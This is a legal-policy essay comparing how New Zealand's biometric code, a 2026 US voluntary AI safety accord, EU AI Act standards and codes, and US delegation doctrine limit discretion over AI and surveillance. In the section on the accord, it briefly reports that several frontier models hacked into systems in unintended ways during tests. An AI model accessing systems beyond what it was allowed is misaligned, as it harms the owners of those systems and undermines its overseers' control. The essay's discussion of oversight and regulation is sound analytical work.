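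The cameras made about 226 million scans, counting repeat visits, and produced 1,742 alerts, or one for roughly every 130,000 scans. Staff confirmed 1,208 of the alerts, leaving nearly a third unconfirmed. In Rotorua, staff wrongly treated a woman as a thief, and the company blamed human error. An evaluation that the company commissioned estimated that the cameras reduced serious harmful behaviour by 16%.

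In June 2025 the Commissioner found that the trial had complied with the Privacy Act. The intrusion was high because the cameras scanned every visitor, but the safeguards reduced it to an acceptable level. No Act or code required those particular safeguards, though the Commissioner's office was monitoring the trial. Another chain could have used the same cameras with a looser watchlist and defended that choice afterwards.

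The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Biometric Processing Privacy Code 2025* (2025) has applied to new systems since 3 November 2025 and to existing ones since 3 August 2026. It covers private companies as well as public bodies, and because it is secondary legislation, companies must comply with it. English police forces, by contrast, need only have regard to the Surveillance Camera Code.

Before an organisation collects biometric information, it must meet four conditions:

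- It has a lawful purpose connected with what it does.
- Biometric processing is necessary for that purpose, meaning that it works and that no alternative with less risk to privacy would reasonably work as well.
- It has put reasonable safeguards in place.
- It believes, on reasonable grounds, that the processing is proportionate to the likely effects on people, including cultural effects on Māori.

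The last condition is stricter for a company acting in its own interest. A public benefit, or a clear benefit to the people scanned, only has to outweigh the risk to privacy, while a private benefit has to outweigh it "to a substantial degree". A supermarket that wants to protect its staff from assault therefore has an easier case than one that wants to reduce its stock losses.

In New Zealand, an organisation that cannot yet show that its system is necessary may run a trial of up to six months and extend it once by up to six more. The supermarket trial lasted more than six months, so it would have needed the extension. A trial exempts the organisation only from the necessity condition, and still needs a lawful purpose, safeguards and a finding of proportionality. This is largely consistent with what the Court of Appeal required of the South Wales trials.

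Organisations must also tell people clearly, before or during collection, that they are collecting biometric information, why, and whether there is an alternative. They do not have to publish their proportionality assessment, and need only state in the notice where people can see it, if it is public, or whether they can ask for it. An organisation can omit the notice if it reasonably believes that giving it would defeat the purpose of the collection, so hidden cameras like those in the Spanish supermarket might still be allowed.

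The clearest rules limit what companies may infer about people. With narrow exceptions, a company may not use biometric information to infer somebody's mood, personality, health or ethnicity. For example, a shop may not use its security cameras to judge whether customers are in a mood to spend. A company may check whether a driver is falling asleep if it reasonably believes this is necessary for safety.

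The Code is much less definite about who may go on a watchlist, the question on which South Wales Police lost its case. It does not list who may be included, so one supermarket could add only people who had assaulted staff, while another could add everyone it had caught stealing. Each would have to justify its choice as necessary and proportionate. The main limit on a shop's discretion is therefore its own assessment, though a regulator can reject that assessment without waiting for a court case.

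Under the Privacy Act, people can complain to the Commissioner and then to a tribunal, which can award up to NZ$350,000 in damages. The Commissioner can also issue a compliance notice ordering an organisation to fix a breach. The maximum fine for ignoring a notice is NZ$10,000, which is small for a supermarket chain, so publicity and damages are probably the greater threat.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

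On 29 September 2026 the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an agreement with President Trump on the safety of frontier models, the most capable AI systems. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the agreement's four layers. A company should have internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and whether it behaves as its developers intend. An internal team should check that the controls work, an external auditor or evaluator should assess them, and an independent board committee should oversee the other three layers.

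The controls should cover risks from cyber attacks and from biological and chemical weapons. They should also prevent models from hacking into systems "in unintended ways", as several signatories' models had recently done during tests.

The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, lists the commitments. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to have the board committee meet to review compliance.

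Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies may also hire them a month before the internal standards have to exist. An auditor can check whether a company's controls work, but the company decides what the controls should achieve.

The Accord imposes no legal penalty for a breach and mentions only that laws or regulations may follow. Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described it as "a start". A company that misses the January date faces bad publicity and perhaps a greater chance that Congress will legislate.

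General consumer law may apply to a company that lies about its compliance. US law prohibits deceptive business practices, whether or not the company was required to make the promise. In August 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay $930,000 in total (FTC press release, 2026). The FTC had accused the firms of deceiving customers about an AI marketing service. The case did not involve the Accord, but a company that announced an audit that never happened might face a similar charge. A company that openly abandoned the Accord would probably not have deceived anyone.

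A voluntary commitment can be more precise than a binding rule. "Hire an external auditor by 31 December" is clearer than anything in New Zealand's proportionality test, but only the New Zealand rule is backed by a regulator.

### When a vague rule protects the company

When the state enforces a code against a company, the company becomes the one subject to power, like the passer-by, and can object that it could not tell from the rule what it had to do. *The Sunday Times* made this kind of argument against the law of contempt in 1979.

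If the state wants to punish, Article 7 of the Convention also applies. It prohibits punishment for something that was not an offence at the time. In *Kokkinakis v Greece* (1993), the Strasbourg court held that Article 7 also requires the law to define offences clearly enough for people to know what will make them liable, if necessary with the help of the courts' interpretation. Article 7 covers only criminal penalties, but the court looks at what a measure does as well as its label, so a regulator's large punitive fine could qualify.

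The US Supreme Court dealt with the same problem in *FCC v Fox Television Stations* (2012). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates indecency on American television, used to treat brief and isolated moments more leniently. While that policy was in force, Cher and Nicole Richie swore during live awards shows on Fox in 2002 and 2003, and ABC showed a woman's naked buttocks for about seven seconds in a 2003 episode of *NYPD Blue*. In 2004 the FCC announced that even a single expletive could be indecent. It then applied the stricter approach to the earlier programmes and fined ABC and its affiliated stations about $1.24 million.

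The justices who heard the case unanimously set the decisions aside because the broadcasters had not had fair notice. Justice Kennedy wrote that rules must be clear so that companies know what the law demands and can comply, and so that officials have guidance and do not enforce it arbitrarily. The Strasbourg court raised nearly the same two concerns across *Sunday Times* and *Malone*.

The FCC had not fined Fox, and the government promised not to hold the broadcasts against the company later. Kennedy replied that the protection against vague rules does not leave companies dependent on "noblesse oblige". So a company subject to a vague rule is entitled to more than an official's assurance, for the same reason that passers-by are entitled to more than police self-restraint.

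If Congress enacted the Accord word for word and added a $10 million fine for any model that accessed a system "in unintended ways", a company could fairly argue that the wording did not tell it whether some incidents were offences. For example, engineers might intend a model to attack a test network, and a mistake in the settings might connect it to the internet. The law would also let the government choose which of several similar incidents to punish, perhaps according to which company it disliked. A rule requiring companies to isolate test networks from the internet and report any unauthorised access within 72 hours would leave a company little to argue about, and would do more for the owners of the systems its models broke into.

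Some companies prefer a loose standard because they can argue that almost anything meets it, although a precise one is easier to evade. American courts tolerate more vagueness in economic regulation than in criminal law because businesses can take advice or ask the regulator, as the Supreme Court held in *Hoffman Estates v Flipside* (1982).

New Zealand's compliance notices avoid much of the problem. A supermarket may not know in advance whether its watchlist is proportionate, but a notice describes the breach, and the offence is ignoring the notice. The general rule can therefore stay flexible without exposing the company to a fine for guessing wrong. However, customers remain subject to an unlawful watchlist until the regulator finds it.

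### A council that relies on its supplier's promises

Suppose the council replaces its fraud software with a model from one of the six companies. The model reads benefit claimants' files and recommends to staff which payments they should investigate. A claimant challenges the scheme under Article 8, and the council replies that its supplier has signed the Accord, monitors its models, employs an outside auditor and reports to an independent board committee.

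The legality test applies to the council and not to the supplier.

| Part of the legality test | Do the supplier's commitments help? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Basis in domestic law | No | The council needs a power under UK law to investigate claims. A company's promise to a US president cannot provide one. |
| Accessibility | Partly | The Accord is public. The company's internal standards and its auditor's findings may not be. |
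| Foreseeability | No | The commitments concern hacking, weapons and alignment. They do not indicate whose files the council will examine or what triggers an investigation. |
| Protection against arbitrariness | Not by themselves | Council staff can still choose whom to investigate, and the company can abandon its promises. |

A promise helps with accessibility only if people can read it. In September 2026 the American advocacy group ARI and its allies wrote to President Trump asking him to publish a separate voluntary framework, under which the federal government reviews frontier models (ARI, 2026). A council whose supplier relied on that framework would have been pointing to a document that claimants could not see.

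The council's best argument is that courts consider all the layers together, as the Supreme Court did in *Catt*, and it could present the supplier's commitments as one more layer on top of data protection law. But every layer in *Catt* limited what the police did with the information, whereas the Accord limits what the company does. Even a perfectly aligned model will examine one street's claims and ignore another's if a manager tells it to.

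The commitments may matter more at the later proportionality stage. If an auditor has found that the model does not leak files or access systems without authorisation, the risk to claimants is smaller. The commitments do not discharge the equality duty, which the council cannot delegate. Testing whether a model helps with biological weapons also does not show whether it flags disabled claimants too often.

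The council can make some of the supplier's voluntary commitments enforceable by writing them into its own rules. Its contract could require the supplier to provide each audit report and to give 30 days' notice before changing the model. Its published policy could then commit the council to suspending the system if a report is late, and to testing each new version on old cases before using it. A claimant could enforce that policy against the council without suing the supplier.

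The policy would still need the parts that no supplier can write, such as which claims the model may examine, what can trigger an investigation and who reviews the result. If the supplier refuses to share its audit reports for commercial reasons, that will probably not excuse the council, just as a similar refusal did not excuse South Wales Police.

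## Codes and technical standards written outside the legislature

The council can make its supplier's promises enforceable by copying them into its own policy. Lawmakers can do something similar for a whole industry. They write a general duty, leave the detail to a standards body or a group of experts, and make it easier for anyone who follows the resulting standard or code to prove compliance. The EU's AI Act does this for high-risk AI systems, which include software for recruiting staff, deciding on benefits and some police work. The Act does not bind a British council, but it binds British companies that sell such systems in the EU.

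### From a general duty to a presumption

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, use suitable data, keep logs and design the system so that people can oversee it. The Act does not specify an acceptable error rate. In May 2023 the European Commission, the EU's executive, asked two standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards on these subjects. Both are private associations of national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and the British Standards Institution.

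The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the procedure. A joint committee called JTC 21 drafts the standards, and experts from industry, academia and civil society join it through their national bodies. Commission officials attend its meetings as observers but do not write the text. After CEN and CENELEC publish a standard, the Commission checks it against the Act and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette.

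The reference gives a technical document legal effect. According to *Article 40* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the law then presumes that a system following the harmonised standard meets the Act's requirements, as far as the standard covers them. Suppose a standard required recruitment software to log every change to how it ranks applicants. If a provider's software did this, a regulator who thought the logs inadequate would have to prove it. A provider using its own logging method might comply equally well, but would have to show that it did.

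Providers of biometric systems, such as facial recognition software, can assess their own systems if they have followed harmonised standards. Otherwise, they must bring in an outside assessor.

### One standard and a later start

CEN and CENELEC missed their April 2025 deadline for standards supporting the AI Act and an extended deadline of August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). EN 18286, which CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls the first standard in support of the Act, came out in July 2026. It covers quality management, meaning the procedures a provider needs for running its AI work. The Commission's reference to it took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. The other standards were still in development that month.

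Even the legal effect of EN 18286 is slightly uncertain. Article 40 grants the presumption for one section of the Act, which sets requirements for the AI system itself, but the duty to have a quality management system is in the next section. EU lawmakers seem to have assumed that the presumption covers both sections, because a 2026 amendment refers to it that way. A court would probably read Article 40 the same way.

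The missing standards also delayed the Act's rules on high-risk systems, which were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Its preamble gives the late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities as reasons. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the delay only postpones the problem.

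Two private associations had therefore helped to delay an EU law by 16 months, though nobody had voted to give them that influence. The European Commission had an alternative under *Article 41*, which allows it to write "common specifications" itself in certain circumstances, including when the standards bodies miss their deadline.

### Two codes of practice

The Commission has not yet asked for standards on general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. Providers of these models can follow a code of practice instead. Independent experts wrote it, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to providers of the most advanced models.

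The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and must show in other ways that it meets the AI Act's duties on transparency and copyright. Euronews (2025) reported that Meta refused to sign and said the code restricted innovation. The Act still applies to Meta.

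This code addresses only providers. A later code, on marking and labelling AI-generated content, also covers deployers. Six independent experts drafted it with contributions from over 180 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). Providers are to mark AI-generated output so that software can detect it. Deployers are to label deepfakes. They are also to label AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

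According to the European Commission (2026), 95 organisations have signed the code's section for providers and 192 have signed the section for deployers. The providers include Meta, and the deployers include the airline Lufthansa and two public bodies, the National Bank of Romania and the European Court of Auditors.

| Document | Who wrote it | Whom it addresses | Legal effect | Status in early December 2026 |
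|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standards for high-risk systems | JTC 21, for CEN and CENELEC | Mainly providers | Presumption of conformity | One in force; the duties it supports start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| General-purpose AI code | Independent experts | Providers | Signatories can use it to show compliance, without a presumption | Judged adequate by the Commission; fines possible since August 2026 |
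| Marking and labelling code | Six independent experts | Providers and deployers | The same | Judged adequate; the duties have applied since August 2026, with extra time until 2 December for systems already on sale |

Formally, the codes have much less force than the standards. According to the preamble to the 2026 amendments, the codes have "limited legal effect", and the amendments removed the Commission's power to approve a code by a formal legal act. The Commission now publishes an assessment of whether a code is adequate.

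A voluntary code can still limit an organisation's discretion in practice. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* states that enforcement for signatories will focus on whether they follow the code. According to the Commission, organisations that choose another method have to convince the authorities that it is adequate, and different national authorities may assess it separately.

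A small news site might publish AI-written reports on a local election without an editor reading them. If the site signs the code and puts its labels where the code recommends, an inspector will check it against the code. If it does not sign and puts a line of grey text at the foot of the page, it has to persuade the inspector that readers will notice the label. The site breaks the law only if its label fails the Act's own test, but a small publisher without a lawyer would be sensible to sign.

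The experts who drafted the code had considerable influence over what a normal label looks like, even though the code adds no duties to the Act. A site can at least read the code for free and use a different approach if it has a better one.

### Article 26 and the provider's instructions

From December 2027, a deployer of a high-risk system will have less freedom to ignore what the provider writes. It must take measures to ensure that it uses the system in line with the "instructions for use accompanying the systems", according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. These instructions are information that the provider supplies, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. A deployer that breaches Article 26 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

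A sentence in a private company's manual can limit what another organisation may lawfully do. Suppose the maker of a recruitment tool has tested it only on experienced workers, so it writes in the manual that employers should not use the tool to rank apprenticeship applicants. A firm that does so anyway may breach the Act, although no legislator considered apprenticeships. If the maker tests the next version on school leavers and deletes the sentence, the same use becomes lawful.

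This arrangement makes sense because the provider knows how it trained and tested the system, and the deployer usually does not. The Act also requires the provider to describe the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks, and the provider cannot authorise anything the Act prohibits, such as most live facial recognition by police.

Providers have a commercial interest in cautious instructions. An instruction such as "check every result carefully" costs the provider nothing and lets it blame the deployer for errors, while the deployer has to find the staff to do the checking. A large employer can negotiate the wording before buying, but a school that buys a standard product will probably have to accept it.

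A deployer that follows the instructions still has other duties. It must appoint competent people to oversee the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell people when the system helps to make decisions about them. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the regulator and stop using the system.

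A public authority cannot use the instructions, or a supplier's promises, in place of its own published rules. The instructions may not even be public, because the Act requires providers to put instructions for most high-risk uses in a public EU database but exempts systems for policing, migration and border control. Someone whom the police identify with such a system will not be able to read the instructions meant to limit its use.

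### How much a public body may hand over

The EU's main limit on handing power to outside bodies comes from a case brought by Meroni, an Italian steelmaker. In the 1950s, the High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a predecessor of the Commission, let two private bodies run a fund that spread the extra cost of imported scrap among steelmakers. Meroni challenged an order to pay into it.

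In *Meroni v High Authority* (1958), the Court of Justice annulled the High Authority's order. It held that an authority may delegate clearly defined executive powers if it can review their use strictly against objective criteria. The authority may not delegate a wide discretion that lets the other body make economic policy, because that transfers responsibility. Nor may it free that body from duties that would bind the authority itself. The High Authority had to give reasons for its decisions and answer to the court, but the scrap bodies to which it had delegated powers were not under the same duties.

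In *United Kingdom v Parliament and Council* (C-270/12, 2014), the court applied the rule more generously to an EU agency. A 2012 regulation let the European Securities and Markets Authority ban short selling (betting that a share price will fall) in an emergency. The British government argued that this gave the agency too much discretion. The court disagreed because the regulation precisely limited the power. The agency could act only against a cross-border threat to markets or financial stability that national authorities had not dealt with adequately. It also had to consider listed factors, consult another body and review any ban at least every three months. Courts could review its decisions.

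On this reasoning, the AI standards look both better and worse than the short-selling power. CEN and CENELEC cannot ban anything, a provider may ignore their standards, and the Commission decides whether to publish the reference to them. A defender could say that the Commission has only asked for advice that it may reject, and has not delegated a decision.

The financial agency had to apply fairly specific criteria, whereas the AI Act asks for an "appropriate" level of accuracy. If a committee decides how much worse a recruitment tool may perform for women than for men, it is deciding how much inequality is acceptable. The Commission can refuse the standard, but to review the committee's decision properly it would need its own view of the right figure, and the Act does not give one. Most committee members are also volunteers whose employers can spare them, so large companies can take part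 more easily than a charity for disabled jobseekers.

The Court of Justice has not decided whether AI standards comply with *Meroni*. The argument that they do not is strongest for standards that settle questions of fairness or rights, and weak for those that only specify something like the format of a log.

### Standards as law that people can read

The Court of Justice decided in *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (C-613/14, 2016) that a harmonised standard is part of EU law. The floors and ceilings of a youth centre in Dublin had cracked. The builder blamed the crushed rock under the floors, which contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell, and sued the supplier. The Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether it could interpret the European standard for that kind of rock.

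The Court of Justice held that it could interpret the standard. A private organisation had written it, but at the Commission's request and under its supervision, and the Commission had published the reference to it. The Court also held that the standard did not bind the Irish court on how to prove that the rock breached the contract. If a case depends on the wording of an AI standard, a national judge can therefore ask the Court of Justice what the wording means. An ordinary job applicant could hardly ever challenge the Commission's decision to publish the reference directly, because EU law gives individuals little standing, but might persuade a national court to refer the question.

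Making standards part of the law creates a problem of access, because standards bodies sell them. In *Stichting Rookpreventie Jeugd* (C-160/20, 2022), a Dutch foundation against youth smoking objected to the methods that an EU directive required laboratories to use to measure tar and nicotine. The methods came from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and the EU had never published them. The foundation argued that smokers inhale more than the laboratory machines measure, because their fingers and lips partly cover tiny holes in the cigarette filter that the machines leave open.

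The court upheld the directive but held that the ISO standards could not bind the general public, because the Official Journal had not published them. The standards could still bind the tobacco companies, which were able to buy them through national standards bodies.

*Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know v Commission* (C-588/21 P, 2024) went further. Two non-profit organisations had asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, three of them on toy safety. The Commission refused, to protect the commercial interests of the standards body that sold them. The Court of Justice ruled against the Commission because there was an overriding public interest in disclosure. The rule of law requires free access to EU law, so that people can check whether the companies it applies to are obeying it.

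The court also reasoned that anyone who wants to challenge the presumption must show that the product does not follow the standard or that the standard itself is defective, and cannot do either without reading the standard. This applies equally to a rejected job applicant and a parent worried about a toy.

The judgment gives people a strong claim to a copy of a harmonised standard from the Commission, but it does not abolish the standards bodies' copyright or require them to post everything online. It concerned standards that were already part of EU law, so its reasoning does not clearly extend to drafts. DIN (2026) offered the draft of EN 18286 from €149.80 while the public could still comment on it.

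The drafting is also hard to follow from outside. In December 2024 an organisation preparing a report on AI standards put questions to the Commission. At a meeting the next month it asked which transparency rules apply to CEN and CENELEC and how varied the experts on JTC 21 are, according to the European Ombudsman, whose office investigates complaints about EU institutions. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). She can only recommend changes, which the Commission may decline.

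### Private rule-making in the United States

American constitutional law begins with a stricter principle. The Bituminous Coal Conservation Act of 1935 let the largest coal producers and a majority of the miners agree on working hours that then bound every other producer. In *Carter v Carter Coal* (1936), the US Supreme Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because the Act gave power over competitors to private people whose interests might conflict with theirs, rather than to an official presumed to be disinterested.

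Private bodies may still help a public one. In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v Adkins* (1940), the court upheld a revised coal scheme under which boards of producers proposed prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. The court confirmed this approach by six votes to three in *FCC v Consumers' Research* (2025). The FCC, which regulates telecoms, runs a fund that subsidises phone and internet services for rural areas, schools and people on low incomes. A private company estimates how much the fund will need, and the FCC uses the estimate to set what telecoms companies pay. The majority found that the company only advised the FCC, which made the decisions.

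An American judge would probably see the European standards as closer to the 1940 coal scheme than to the 1935 one, because the Commission requests each standard and can refuse to publish the reference. However, it cannot rewrite the text, whereas the coal commission could rewrite prices. The American test, like *Meroni*, depends on how seriously the public body reviews what it receives. A Commission official reading a long standard under pressure from a missed deadline may find it difficult to use the legal power to refuse.

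Some American states have instead looked to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. Its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) is a voluntary guide to governing AI systems and finding, measuring and managing their risks. The objection in *Carter* does not apply to a law that refers to the framework, because NIST is a public body.

The clearest example now in force is the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It prohibits certain uses of AI, such as deploying a system with intent to discriminate unlawfully. It protects a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review if the company substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's guide to generative AI or another recognised framework. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act.

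Texan law refers to the latest version of NIST's framework, so NIST, a federal agency, can change a defence in Texan law without a vote in the Texan legislature. "Another recognised framework" could also include ISO's standard for managing AI, which private experts wrote and ISO sells. The more practical problem is that NIST did not write its framework as a test of liability. The framework lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate, so two companies with very different tolerances could both argue that they comply.

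Colorado has moved away from this model. Its 2024 AI Act required deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk systems and to run a risk management programme, for which the NIST framework was one of the benchmarks. A company that found and corrected a violation could also use its compliance with the framework as a defence. The legislature postponed the Act from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 before it took effect. The new law, due to start on 1 January 2027, mainly requires companies to tell people about automated decisions and let them ask for human review. It drops the duty to run a risk management programme. Companies that spent 2025 matching their paperwork to the framework will therefore get much less legal benefit in Colorado than they expected.

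### From "human oversight" to a staff rota

Many people end up writing a single rule, such as the EU AI Act's requirement that people be able to oversee recruitment software effectively. That requirement would apply, for example, if a European logistics firm used software that rejected 400 applicants for a warehouse job.

The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out the oversight rules that lawmakers wrote themselves. Oversight must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it, and must remain aware that people tend to trust machines too readily. Article 14 does not say how long a person should spend on a case or how many reviewers an employer needs. For systems that identify people remotely from their biometric data, it requires at least two competent people to confirm a match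 separately, though EU or national law can exempt the police. The lawmakers could therefore have set a number of reviewers for recruitment, but chose not to.

JTC 21 now has to decide what evidence of human oversight is good enough. Its draft standard on the subject, prEN 18229-3, was published for comment in September 2026 and is meant mainly for organisations that put systems on the market or into service, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist might ask whether recruitment software has an override button, while an experiment might mix 20 wrongly rejected applications into a pile of 200 and count how many the recruiters reinstate. A provider's software could pass the checklist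 but do badly in the experiment.

Suppose the provider's instructions state that a trained recruiter should review every rejection before the employer sends it. This limits the employer's discretion, because an employer who skips the reviews breaches Article 26. But the provider does not know how many applicants the employer will have and does not pay its recruiters, so the instructions do not specify how long each review should take.

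Finally, a manager at the logistics firm writes the rota. Article 26 preserves the employer's freedom to organise its staff, so the manager can assign one recruiter for one seven-hour day. That leaves 63 seconds for each of the 400 applicants. With three recruiters, each applicant would get just over three minutes.

| Stage | Who chooses | What they settle | What they leave to the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
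| Article 14 | The European Parliament and the Council of member states' ministers | People must be able to understand, override and stop the system | How to prove that they can |
| Harmonised standard | JTC 21 and the national standards bodies; the Commission accepts or refuses the result | What evidence is good enough | Which measures suit a particular product |
| Instructions for use | The provider | Which results a person reviews, and with what training | Who does it and how quickly |
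| Rota | The employer's manager | One recruiter, 63 seconds per applicant | Nothing |

The manager's choice probably matters most to the applicants, and it is the one the public is least likely to see. The firm must tell applicants it uses the software, and they can ask it to explain the software's role in the decision, but it does not have to publish its rota.

A private employer can keep using AI software without complying with Article 26 if the provider put it on the market before 2 December 2027 and has not significantly changed its design since. If the provider designed such software for public authorities, the authorities that use it have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

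If Article 26 applies, a regulator could argue that a recruiter with 63 seconds per applicant lacks the "necessary support" the Article requires. The firm would reply that it followed the instructions exactly. Unless the final standard or the provider sets a minimum time, the firm will learn what "necessary" means only when a regulator or court decides its case.
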